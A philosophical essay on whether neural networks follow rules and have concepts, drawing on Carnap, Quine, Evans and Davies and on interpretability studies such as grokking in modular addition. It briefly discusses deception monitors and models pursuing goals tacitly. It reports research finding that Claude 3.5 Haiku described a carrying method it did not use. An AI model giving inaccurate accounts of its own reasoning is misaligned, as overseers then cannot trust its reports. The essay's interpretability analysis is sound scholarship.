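Structure analysis can uncover a rule that isn't written in the blueprint. Similarly, an engineer can work out how fast a car can accelerate even though this isn't written on any part of the engine. So we can't rule out Carnap's method just because a network contains no written rules of use.

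The general answers that made the method attractive are much harder to get. Calculating the response to a single input from the weights just means running the network, as one would in the behaviouristic method. Running it on every possible input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens. The investigator needs a derivation that covers all of them without going through them one by one, and the network may have billions of weights. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models (2025)* lists the models' scale and complexity among the reasons they are not straightforward to interpret.

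Even an exact general formula may not be in useful terms. Take the earlier invented layer of three neurons with activations *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0). If we count a reading above 1 as "active", the direction is active if and only if

0.6*a*₁ − 0.8*a*₂ > 1.

This condition covers every possible case, but it applies to activations, and the investigator wants one that applies to texts, such as "contains Arabic script". To get it, the investigator has to work back through all the earlier layers, and the result might be a long list of special cases that matches no property anyone has a name for.

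The other difference from the robot is that an internal direction has no labelled input. When a predicate is entered at C, the investigator knows which expression is being tested, and the output organ has a fixed response for "yes". The direction that Bricken and colleagues connected with Arabic script is neither a word nor an answer, so the investigator has to decide whether its activity counts as affirming something, how much activity is enough, and what it affirms. The activity might mean that the present token is in Arabic script or that the next one probably will be, because the direction is active on Arabic script and also makes more of it likely.

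Carnap's method is a closer fit for the *words* a language model uses, because a prompt can contain both a predicate and a description. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen puts a language model in the robot's place. The prompt defines a concept and describes an individual, and the model classifies the individual as falling under the concept or not. This is the behaviouristic method, since it doesn't use the weights. But Allen supplies the definition, whereas Carnap's investigator was trying to discover it. A correct answer may show that the model can apply the definition in the prompt, but it doesn't show what the word would have meant for the model without it. That suits Allen's purpose, which is to help philosophers compare a proposed definition with the facts recorded in a knowledge base such as Wikidata.

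The lesson of the unicorn still applies to directions. Suppose every Arabic text in a researcher's collection comes from one website and begins with the same line of code. A direction that is active on exactly those texts could be responding to the script or to the code, and collecting more texts from that website would not show which. To find out, the researcher has to write texts that contain one without the other, even if no such text exists anywhere else.

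### Quine's objection

Carnap was arguing against a passage in Quine's *The Problem of Meaning in Linguistics* (1953) about a lexicographer working on an unfamiliar language. The lexicographer starts with things that people in all cultures pick out, such as apples and rabbits, and matches sentences to the circumstances in which speakers use them. Further from common observation, he has less to check a translation against and relies more on imagining himself in the speaker's place and on keeping the dictionary simple. Quine compares this with reconstructing Hercules from his foot, but with the difference that there was a definite Hercules to be mistaken about, while in the case of the dictionary there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about".

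Quine said this holds only "pending some definition of synonymy". Carnap's paper offers such a definition, and if it is acceptable, whether Karl means "horse" or "horse or unicorn" is a question of fact.

Carnap's appeal to unicorns does not answer Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine holds that we may compare meanings only through people's dispositions to respond openly to stimulation that others can observe. In his example, a linguist hears someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, then tries the word in many other situations. What Quine calls the word's stimulus meaning consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to "Gavagai?" and those that would prompt dissent. Like Carnap's intensions, stimulus meanings extend to unreal cases, and they distinguish "unicorn" from "goblin" because different sights would prompt assent to each.

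Yet the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" would be the same whether the word referred to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to parts of rabbits still attached to the animal. Anyone who points at one of these also points at the others. The linguist could ask whether this is the *same* gavagai as that one, but first has to translate "same". The speaker's answers suggest that gavagais are whole rabbits if the expression means "is the same as", but the same answers suggest that they are rabbit stages if it means "is a stage of the same animal as". By adjusting the translations of other words, the linguist can make either translation fit everything the speaker is disposed to say.

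Quine concludes that two complete translation manuals could both fit all of a people's dispositions to speak and still give incompatible translations of many sentences. This is his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation. He holds that no further fact would make one manual right, which is a stronger claim than that we may never know which one is right.

He also considers whether the answer could be found in a bilingual speaker's brain. A bilingual may well have a fixed way of matching the sentences of two languages, stored somehow in the nerves. But another bilingual could match them differently and still speak both languages in the same way. Examining the first speaker's nerves would reveal which translation manual that speaker uses, but would not show that it is the correct one.

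### What a complete blueprint leaves open

Someone who fully knows how a machine works is not limited to evidence from its outward behaviour. Two networks might produce the same output for every input, although one identifies Arabic script once and uses the result in several tasks, while the other identifies it afresh for each task. An observer could find this difference by examining the networks' weights, but not from the behavioural evidence Quine allows. Yoes, writing about *Word and Object*, argues that Quine's wider commitment to natural science does not require behaviourism. Someone who shares that commitment can therefore count a network's internal organisation as evidence about what its states mean, though a follower of Quine might reply that such differences are irrelevant to meaning.

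A blueprint also settles disputes like the one over "Pferd", at least in principle, because an investigator can use it to calculate how the robot would respond to a unicorn at input A. Carnap's linguist asks Karl to judge imaginary cases, but Quine wanted the investigator to judge what the speaker would do if stimulated. Calculating the robot's response is the kind of judgement Quine wanted.

A machine's blueprint does not settle whether one of its states represents rabbits or rabbit stages. Any state that becomes active in the presence of a rabbit also becomes active in the presence of a rabbit stage, and tracing the circuit behind it only reveals more states to interpret. If a state seems to register that two sightings were of the same rabbit, an investigator can instead read it as registering two stages of one animal. To exclude the odd readings, the investigator needs a principle that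 connects physical states with contents, such as a preference for the simplest interpretation, and the blueprint does not supply one. The ambiguity rarely matters in practice, because a monitor that detects deception would raise the alarm on the same occasions as one that detects stages of deception.

A more serious problem is that a blueprint need not separate what a word means from what the system believes. In the 1953 essay, Quine had already doubted that a speaker's language can be separated from the world as the speaker conceives it. Carnap gives the example of the oldest chemistry textbooks, which listed many properties of sulphuric acid without indicating which of them defined it. Chemists settled on the molecular formula only later. His robot avoids the problem because it is designed to reason only from the description on the card. A language model that reads about liquid iron at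 60 °F has no such separation built in. The same training shaped both its use of the word "iron" and whatever it has learned about when iron melts, and its weights are not labelled as belonging to one or the other.

The inference from "this text is in Arabic script" to "it runs from right to left" raises the same problem. Researchers with access to all of a model's weights might establish that it makes this inference, but they would still have to decide whether the inference is part of the concept of Arabic script or just something the model has learned about Arabic script. A complete list of a machine's responses also doesn't show which of them are mistakes, and Saul Kripke later used this point in an argument about machines and rules.

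## The objection that a network has no explicit rules

Carnap's investigator could calculate what a robot's words meant because engineers had built the robot to deduce its answers from written descriptions. Nobody designs the steps by which a trained network sorts texts, and no sentence among its weights says when a given direction should become active. This suggests an objection:

1. To decide by rules of use whether a system has a concept, one must identify the rules that the system follows.
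2. An investigator can identify a system's rules only if they are explicit.
3. A trained network has no explicit rules.
4. So nobody can decide by rules of use whether a trained network has a concept.

The argument is a reconstruction of a natural doubt about the method and does not come from any one philosopher. Its conclusion follows from its premises, provided "explicit" means the same thing in lines 2 and 3.

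Line 1 limits the objection to whether the network uses an internal state in the way a concept requires. The objection doesn't affect whether researchers' word "feature" applies to a network, because the rules that matter there are the researchers' own, and they can write those down.

### What "explicit" can mean

People call a rule "explicit" in three different situations. Someone may state the rule, as when a chess teacher tells a pupil that bishops move diagonally. A system may store the rule and consult it, as when a simple chess program that can't state the rule looks up each piece's legal moves in a table before it plays. Or an observer may be able to infer the rule from behaviour, as a spectator who knows nothing about chess could work out how bishops move by watching enough games.

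A rule can be explicit in one of these ways and not in the others. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner (2005) distinguishes what a person explicitly *knows* from what the person's mind explicitly *represents*. The usual signs of explicit knowledge are conscious access, verbal report and voluntary control. Much of the information the visual system processes never becomes conscious, but Steiner thinks the brain probably represents it explicitly.

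It is also hard to say what storing a rule involves. Steiner quotes a definition by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, on which a system explicitly encodes its rules if and only if some mapping connects the rules, written in a standard notation, with the system's physical states. Steiner objects that this doesn't specify what kind of mapping counts. If any mapping counts, almost every orderly machine qualifies, since one can pair each rule with whatever mechanism makes the machine conform to it. A second definition, by the psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner, requires an internal state whose function is to indicate the content. Steiner asks whether a network's connection weights would then count, given that the same weights can hold many pieces of knowledge at once. Line 3 is false on a loose enough definition, so the objector needs a stricter one that requires the system to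 consult the rule as well as contain something that corresponds to it.

Daniel Dennett drew a closely related distinction in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). Spitzer explains and defends it in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An explicit representation is a physical item that has a meaning and that the system containing it can interpret and use. An implicit representation is anything that follows logically from the explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it never derives that conclusion.

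Dennett's example of a tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but it does not contain the sentence "2 + 2 = 4" or any general law of arithmetic. The laws aren't implicit in it either, because it stores no statements from which they would follow. Its engineers arranged the circuits to produce the right answers, giving it what Dennett calls a "dispositional competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions". Spitzer contrasts this calculator with one that looks up each sum in a stored table. The lookup calculator uses its table entries as representations, while Dennett's does not use its circuits that way and adds because of how they are built. A user who saw only the answers could not tell the two calculators apart.

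One might object that a skill isn't the kind of thing a system can represent. Spitzer answers with the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. She argues that the calculator's circuits meet both conditions because they carry information about how to add and engineers designed them for that purpose. Her argument relies on an everyday notion of information, which she admits is vague. But the objection to networks doesn't depend on whether "representation" is the right word, because anyone who examines a calculator's circuits can identify its rules even though they are tacit.

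Bricken and colleagues connected the direction A/1/3450 with Arabic script. Its activity is a candidate for an explicit representation of that script, because the rest of the computation uses that activity. The rule for when the direction should become active is at most tacit, because the weights make it active on Arabic characters without any part of the network first looking up a condition.

### Rules that people follow without stating them

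If "explicit" means "stated by the system", line 2 implies that nobody can identify most of the rules of human languages. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and asked them to complete a sentence about the pair. Most said "wugs", with the *z* sound of "dogs" rather than the *s* sound of "cats". They had never heard the word, so they could not have memorised its plural. Few adults could state the rule that governs the choice of sound, but Berko could identify it from what the children said.

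Social rules are often harder to state than grammatical ones. Spitzer describes an example from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticizing artificial intelligence. Someone choosing a present to take to a dinner party may consider flowers but won't consider twenty cans of tuna, despite having no list of unsuitable presents. Dreyfus concluded that common sense is a skill, and that programmers could never capture it in a database of facts and rules. He thought that computers could not be intelligent because everything in them had to be explicit. This criticism of the AI of his day is nearly the reverse of the present objection, which is that nobody can assess a network's concepts because its rules are not explicit.

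Carnap doesn't suppose that people learned to talk about everyday things from written rules, although he introduces the linguistic framework for numbers by laying down its rules, which may seem to support the objector. He says most people accepted the everyday language early in life as a matter of course. They evaluate observations by rules when they decide whether there is a piece of paper on the desk, but usually, Carnap says, "as a matter of habit rather than a deliberate, rational procedure". A philosopher can write the rules down afterwards, in what he calls a rational reconstruction. He assigns this work to "pure" rather than psychological epistemology, so its results are standards for weighing evidence and need not describe what goes on in anyone's head.

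That is enough for some purposes, but an investigator who wants to know which rules a system actually uses needs more than a reconstruction. Female crickets find a mate by walking towards the male's song. Research by Barbara Webb, which Spitzer reports from a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, found that the cricket's breathing tube is built to carry sound at the frequency of her species' song, and that each burst of the song sets off a turn and a short walk in its direction. This is much simpler than the process one might suppose, in which she recognises the song of her own species, works out where it is coming from, and then plans a route. The three-step description correctly predicts where she will end up, but no part of her carries out the steps separately.

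### Why some rules must work without being consulted

According to an old argument, people cannot make every inference by consulting stored rules, even unconsciously. Lewis Carroll gave a version of it in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). It applies to even the simplest inference, such as the step from "Socrates is short and Socrates is ugly" to "Socrates is short". Suppose a system can take this step only by consulting a stored rule that whenever "A and B" is true, A is true. It still has to apply the rule to the premise. If that takes a second rule, applying the second rule takes a third, and so on, and the system never reaches its conclusion. To reach it, the system must at some point pass from one state to the next without consulting a rule.

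Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about understanding in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A signpost guides a walker only if the walker goes the way it points, and nothing in the signpost itself rules out going the opposite way. Adding a notice to explain the signpost would help only a walker who understood the notice. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which shows in what people do when they obey or break the rule.

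A rule stored in the mind can be misinterpreted just as a rule on a notice can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) considers the suggestion that someone who can add has a general instruction engraved on the mind, and the reply that this instruction is as open to strange interpretations as the "+" sign was. This also counts against line 2. Even an investigator who found the words "add 2" written inside a machine would not yet know its rule, because the machine might use "add" for some other operation. The investigator would have to study how the machine uses the inscription, just as they would have to study how a machine without inscriptions behaves.

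Sellars (1954), in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, used the regress against the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. A rule for using the word "red" is a sentence in a language that can talk about the word "red". A learner who had to obey this rule to acquire the word would already need to know that other language, which has rules too, so the learner would need a third language, and so on. Sellars also saw a difficulty specific to words for what people perceive. "Say 'red' when you see something red" is useful only to someone who can already tell when something is red. Similarly, the instruction "become active when the text is in Arabic script" could not help a network that had no other way to detect Arabic script, and a network that had another way would not need the instruction.

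Robert Brandom gave the name "regulism" to the view that acts are correct or incorrect only because an explicit rule makes them so. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he uses the regress to reject it. He argues that people must treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect in practice before they can put some of those standards into words.

Even the philosophers who rely most heavily on stored representations make an exception for rules. Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on symbols in the brain, and that a thought can affect behaviour only if the system represents its content explicitly. This view might seem to support line 2, but Steiner points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not require a system to explicitly represent the rules it uses to operate on its symbols. Because of the regress, they accepted that some of these rules must be built into the machinery.

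Lewis Smith, who has worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, applies the argument to networks. If someone says that a model understands the concept of Arabic by activating a feature for Arabic, Smith asks how that feature understands the concept. If it does so through another representation of Arabic, the same question arises again. The alternative is that whatever understanding the model has lies in what activates the feature and how the rest of the network uses it. Smith thinks this refutes the idea that each feature has a fixed meaning of its own, so that a complete list of features would completely describe a model.

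Smith makes the same point about chess. A player may well picture the board, but choosing a move on the imagined board is more or less the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point the player must be able to move knights correctly without looking up how they move, and a collection of circuits and habits could provide that ability. Smith borrows much of this argument from Dennett. He warns that a safety researcher who looked only for an explicit representation of a goal might miss one that a model pursues tacitly. Bacteria, for example, behave in ways that promote their own reproduction, although nothing inside them represents that goal.

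The regress shows that a system can follow some rules without consulting them, but not that networks follow any. A falling stone doesn't consult rules either, and it doesn't follow the law of gravity in the way that a speaker follows a rule of grammar. The objector therefore can't require a network to have explicit rules, but can still ask what distinguishes it from a stone.

### Stated rules and operating rules

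Line 3 is false if "explicit" means "stated by the system", because language models readily state rules of grammar, chess and arithmetic. But a model may not work by the rules it states, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers traced how the model computes 36 + 59 and found two main paths running in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum. The other handles only the last digits, responding to the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 by promoting answers ending in 5. The only number of about the right size that ends in 5 is 95, the model's answer. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens, but they found no sign that it had carried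 anything.

Both methods give 95, so the sum alone could not have revealed which one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by predicting human explanations in its training text, and separately learned its own method of adding because that helped it predict correct sums. The part that combines 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic questions, when the model had to predict the publication date in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, which involved adding 36 to 1959.

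The researchers traced the paths in a substitute for the network, in which simpler components approximate some of the original ones, so their account may miss parts of the real computation. The result also concerns only a sum that the model did without writing out steps. If a model first writes out the column addition, its own text becomes part of its input, and the digits it produces next can depend on the 1 it has just carried.

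Text in the input is the nearest thing a language model has to a rule that it stores and consults. An instruction such as "answer in French" stays in the input throughout a conversation, and changing it changes the replies. So line 3 isn't strictly true in this sense either, although it is true of most of what a model does. The instruction also illustrates the regress, because it works only if the weights already enable the model to produce French, and the input contains no further instruction on how to read instructions.

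A mismatch between stated and operating rules would not show that a system has no rules, because people's explanations of themselves can be wrong too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. Psychologists conclude that the shoppers' reports were poor evidence of what governed the choice, not that nothing systematic governed it.

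A model's statements about itself can also be accurate, including statements of a rule it learned from examples. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between things such as apartments, loans and holidays. They gave each attribute a random weight, which set, for example, how much natural light should matter compared with quiet surroundings. The training examples included choices that fitted these weights but did not include the weights. When the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the answers matched the weights reasonably well, and further training made the answers more accurate.

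This doesn't establish that the models had direct access to their internal rule. They could have simulated some choices and inferred the rule from those, as an observer would. Plunkett and colleagues could check the answers only because they had chosen the rule. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the rule in advance, so the model's description of it needs independent confirmation of the kind that Lindsey and colleagues sought.

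In the remaining sense of "explicit", a rule is explicit if an investigator can recover it. Line 2 is then trivially true, since nobody can identify a rule that nobody can recover. But line 3 becomes a claim about what researchers will never find, and the addition study is evidence against it in at least one case. Line 3 is most plausible if it means that a network stores and consults few or no rules, but the regress refutes line 2 on that reading. The objection seems convincing only if "explicit" changes its meaning from one line to the next.

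### Correcting one another and giving reasons

An objector can drop the demand for explicit rules and still hold that people relate to their rules in a way that networks do not. Adults correct a child who calls a fox a dog. If someone says a page is in Arabic, a listener can ask how they know, or object that it is in Farsi. Speakers often cannot state the rules for their words, but they can usually say something to defend a particular use, and they withdraw it when the defence fails.

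Brandom (2018) makes this practice central to his account of meaning. On this account, making a claim means undertaking a commitment, and others may always ask what entitles the speaker to it. Understanding the claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to make it, and what is incompatible with it. Someone who calls a page Arabic is committed to its not being Farsi, and could defend the claim by pointing to the vocabulary. If Brandom is right, a system that never had to justify anything would have no concepts, however reliably it sorted texts.

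Philosophers disagree about how much a speaker must be able to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a demanding standard, on which speakers must decide whether a word applies by consciously engaging with the facts that make the answer right, and a minimal one, on which whatever gives a word its meaning must determine which uses are correct. The demanding standard would count against most networks, but also against much of ordinary speech. For example, a child who says "wugs" can't give a reason for pronouncing the ending as *z*.

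Outwardly, a language model in conversation does much of what Brandom describes: it gives reasons when a user asks for them, points out contradictions and withdraws claims. It is disputed whether this counts as taking part in the practice. A sceptic can cite the addition case, in which the model's stated reason was not what produced its answer, and add that a user's correction normally doesn't change the weights, so the model may repeat its mistake in the next conversation. A defender can reply that the shoppers' reasons were no better, and that corrections do change the weights when developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. But training can also change how a dog behaves, and few people would say that the dog is answerable for its claims. Brandom's criterion is whether the model treats a good objection as a reason to change its mind. A model that gave up right answers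 as readily as wrong ones whenever a user complained would be yielding to pressure instead.

This dispute is about whole systems that can talk. A/1/3450 is a direction in a one-layer model that could not hold a conversation, and nobody can ask it to justify its activity on a Farsi text. If following a rule requires giving and asking for reasons, the direction does not follow one, and its activity on Farsi is a mistake only relative to the label "Arabic" that a researcher might give it. Evidence that it does follow a rule would have to come from how the network works.

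## How a system can follow a rule it does not state

A cyclist who rounds a corner without falling moves as the equations of mechanics require, but we don't conclude that she knows them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* uses this example to ask why we should say that speakers *know* the rules of English, rather than only that the rules describe their speech. The same question arises for a neural network. A rule may describe only the network's outputs, or it may also describe something inside the network that produces them. In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to tell these cases apart for speakers, and Martin Davies later extended it to neural networks.

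### A language of one hundred sentences

Evans imagines a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so the language has 100 sentences. For example, "*Fa*" means that John is bald, and "*Gb*" means that Harry is happy.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of this language. One has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has 21: ten give the reference of each name, ten give the condition under which each predicate is true of a thing, and one states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the thing named. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so a complete record of how a speaker interprets the language would fit both.

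Evans thought that the theories still make different claims about the speaker. If the long theory describes how the speaker works, each of the 100 sentences has its own underlying state. If the short one does, there are twenty states, one for each word. Any two of them that make up a sentence together explain the speaker's response to it, and each state helps to explain the responses to ten sentences. This difference affects what a speaker learns, loses and revises together:

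| | One state for each sentence | One state for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Knowing "*Fa*" and "*Gb*" is no help with "*Fb*" | A speaker who has learned the words from "*Fa*" and "*Gb*" also understands "*Fb*" and "*Ga*" |
| Loss | Damage can remove a single sentence | Losing the state for *a* removes all ten sentences that contain *a* |
| Revision | A correction to "*Fa*" leaves the other sentences alone | Finding out that *a* names Jack, not John, changes ten sentences |

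A speaker who lost the states for both *a* and *F* would lose nineteen sentences rather than twenty, because "*Fa*" contains both words. If researchers kept finding losses that followed this pattern, they would have good reason to prefer the short theory, even though the speaker could not state any of its axioms.

Evans says that such a speaker has tacit knowledge of the axioms but does not believe them. He explains this tacit knowledge as a disposition with a definite physical basis. On Wright's account of his argument, a rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid it, and we might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief could also warn the family, poison an enemy or take small daily doses to build up resistance, whereas the rat's state only leads it to avoid the food. Similarly, the state behind the name *a* only helps the speaker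 to interpret sentences containing *a*.

Wright raises two difficulties for this explanation. The first is that the short theory has 21 axioms, but Evans counts only 20 states. Evans defines each word's state by the judgements about whole sentences that it leads to, so each state already includes knowing how to combine words, and the rule of combination has no state of its own. The second is that someone could keep the theory with 100 axioms and add that a single state of the nervous system is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. That would predict the same joint losses, but not what the ten sentences come to mean when a speaker learns that *a* names Jack. Predicting this requires knowing what the shared state contributes to each sentence, which the short theory's axiom for *a* supplies.

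Wright prefers to treat the theory as something like a computer program and ask how a physical system might embody it, as one might ask how a pigeon finds its way home. He sees no reason why each axiom should then correspond to exactly one physical state. This looser test matters for neural networks because researchers seldom find one part of a network for each step of a rule.

### Davies's conditions

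Davies moved the emphasis from dispositions to causes. *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal 1994) summarises Davies's 1987 account. A person tacitly knows a theory if each of its propositions corresponds to an element inside the person that takes them from explicit premises to explicit conclusions, and if the causal pattern among these elements duplicates the logical pattern of the theory.

In a paper of 1990 Davies asked whether neural networks could meet this standard. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out the three conditions he used:

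- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something.
- **Causal systematicity.** When a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern in what they mean, a single mechanism must be at work in all of them. Davies calls it a "causal common factor".
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs in the group must share a physical property that brings this mechanism into play.

The condition on meaning excludes the stone because its height does not stand for anything, even though gravity is a common cause of all its falls. The condition on causes excludes a system that has memorised each answer separately. A system can meet this condition for some groups of responses and not others. For example, a speaker might meet it for sentences containing *a*, because a single state causes them all, but not for sentences containing *b*, because a separate state causes each one.

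Losing several abilities at once is weak evidence that they share an underlying state unless the lost abilities are just the ones that state would explain. A blow to the head that leaves someone unable to speak removes all 100 sentences, but nobody would infer that one axiom lay behind them. The evidence for a state corresponding to *a* is that some damage removes only the ten sentences containing *a*.

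Heal shows how little Davies's account requires. She imagines someone who carries a spare heart and experiments on it to predict other people's heart rates. The heart's size, layout and muscle resilience would each affect a group of predictions. Changing one of these features would change only the predictions in its group, just as altering one axiom in a theory of hearts would. She concludes that the person would count as having a tacit theory of hearts. Nothing in a spare heart resembles a sentence, but a rule does not have to be sentence-like to guide behaviour. The test is useful for networks because it allows for this, though some may find Heal's conclusion too generous.

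### A network that adds on a circle

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, so a system could answer every question from a table with one entry per pair, just as Evans's speaker has a separate state for each sentence.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) was an early and influential attempt to work out a trained network's whole procedure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind current language models, only on this task. They used about 30% of the pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon answered the training pairs correctly but failed on nearly all the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the training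 answers. Much later in training it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. A table of the training pairs could not have supplied these answers, because it would have had no entries for the other 8,900 or so pairs.

This is evidence of the kind in the first row of Evans's table, but it does not identify the rule. To find the rule, the researchers looked at the weights that turn each number into a list of activations. These weights varied with the number in regular waves, and only a few frequencies were prominent. The researchers described the procedure in three steps.

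The network represents a number *x* by cos(*wx*) and sin(*wx*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for a frequency *k*. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle *wx*. Adding 113 to *x* moves the point through *k* full turns, back to where it started. Numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 therefore share a point, so the network can account for the remainder without dividing.

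**Combining the angles.** To add *a* and *b*, the network needs the point at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). A standard trigonometric identity gives its first coordinate:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives its sine.

**Scoring the answers.** For each possible answer *c*, the network computes

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

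If *c* is the right answer, the angle on the left is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its highest possible value.

One frequency would be enough in perfect arithmetic, but some wrong answers would score almost as highly as the right one. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. Here is the calculation for 100 + 50 if all five have equal weight, which is a simplification:

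| Frequency | Score for 37 (right) | Score for 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 gives 45 and 37 the same value to two decimal places, but frequency 35 gives them clearly different values. Without frequency 35, the totals would be 4.00 and 2.39, so the right answer would still have the higher total, but by less than half the original margin.

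Nanda and colleagues tested the account by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell. These results rule out the comparison with a blow to the head, because the damage depended on which frequency they removed, and the five alone were enough to do the task.

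They also measured the effect of removing the five frequencies throughout training, using only pairs the network had been trained on. Early on, removal had little effect on the network's performance on these pairs. Later it did serious damage, although the intact network's performance had hardly changed. The network had changed how it produced the answers, and this could not be detected from its answers to these pairs alone.

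By Davies's standard, this is a strong case for a tacit rule. The tokens stand for numbers, and the network uses the same few frequencies in all 12,769 sums. Each number also enters the network as the same list of activations whatever it is added to, which gives the inputs the shared physical property Davies required. But the network's parts do not match the parts of Evans's short theory. Each state in his example serves ten sentences out of a hundred, while each frequency contributes to every sum. Removing a frequency therefore weakens every answer at least a little, and some much more than others, instead of deleting one distinct group. Wright allowed for this looser fit between rule and mechanism.

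### Changing the account of the middle step

The researchers understood the network's middle step less well than the other two. Combining the angles by the identity requires multiplying cos(*wa*) by cos(*wb*), but the neurons at this step only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. In 2023 the researchers ran every possible input through the network and found that products of sines and cosines described the results well, but they did not explain how such neurons could multiply.

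One of them later suggested that the neurons were using the fact that

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

These neurons can approximate squares more easily, since a few straight lines joined end to end can roughly follow the curve. Subtracting one approximate square from the other would give an approximate product.

*Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gave a different explanation for a simplified version of the network, which gives the two numbers equal weight before they reach the neurons. Each neuron has its own fixed shift φ, and its input is proportional to

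cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)

The sum *a* + *b* has now appeared inside a cosine, although the network has only added. It is divided by two, however, and the neurons have to undo this. Write ReLU[*z*] for the operation that leaves *z* alone if it is positive and otherwise returns zero. If a neuron with shift φ affects the score of answer *c* in proportion to cos(*wc* + 2φ), then adding up the contributions of many neurons, with shifts spread evenly around the circle, approximates the integral

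∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

taken over one full turn. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under a curve. The result is the score from the last step of the original account, and at no point does the network multiply a cosine of *a* by a cosine of *b*.

The accounts give the same sums but differ on how much each frequency contributes to the score. The factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) makes a frequency's contribution smaller for some pairs than for others with the same sum, whereas exact multiplication would make it equal for all of them. An investigator can look for this dependence on *a* − *b* in a given network. The new account also allowed Yip and colleagues to put a limit on the error of this part of the network without running every pair through it, which is close to the general derivation that Carnap wanted from a robot's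 blueprint.

None of these formulas is written in the weights. The 2023 paper was right that a few frequencies lay behind all the sums, and later work has kept that claim but replaced the explanation of how the neurons combine them. An investigator can therefore be justified in attributing a tacit rule at one level of detail but wrong about the steps below it. The removals support the claim that the network adds by combining angles at five frequencies, but not that it multiplies cosines, because they did not test how the neurons arrived at their result. Separately, rival rules can fit the same behaviour at a single level of detail.

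### A preference without a compact rule

Modular addition may be an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians already had a short description of the task. Lewis Smith gives a harder example, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, with a search through possible continuations.

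Suppose AlphaZero plays move A rather than move B, and A really is much stronger. In one sense AlphaZero knew that A was better. An investigator might sometimes be able to read the reason from the network's estimate of the position. The reason may instead be that a very long search examined many continuations and the positions after A came out better on average. Some variable records the choice of A at the end of the search, but Smith argues that there may be no part of the system, short of the whole, that represents *why* A is better.

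The test's result depends on which responses one asks about. AlphaZero uses search to choose all its moves, and switching the search off would affect them all, so the program certainly follows the rule of searching and then preferring the moves that come out best, a rule its programmers wrote down. But the test may find no rule about chess that explains the preference for A in this position and others like it, because moving a single pawn could lead the search to favour B.

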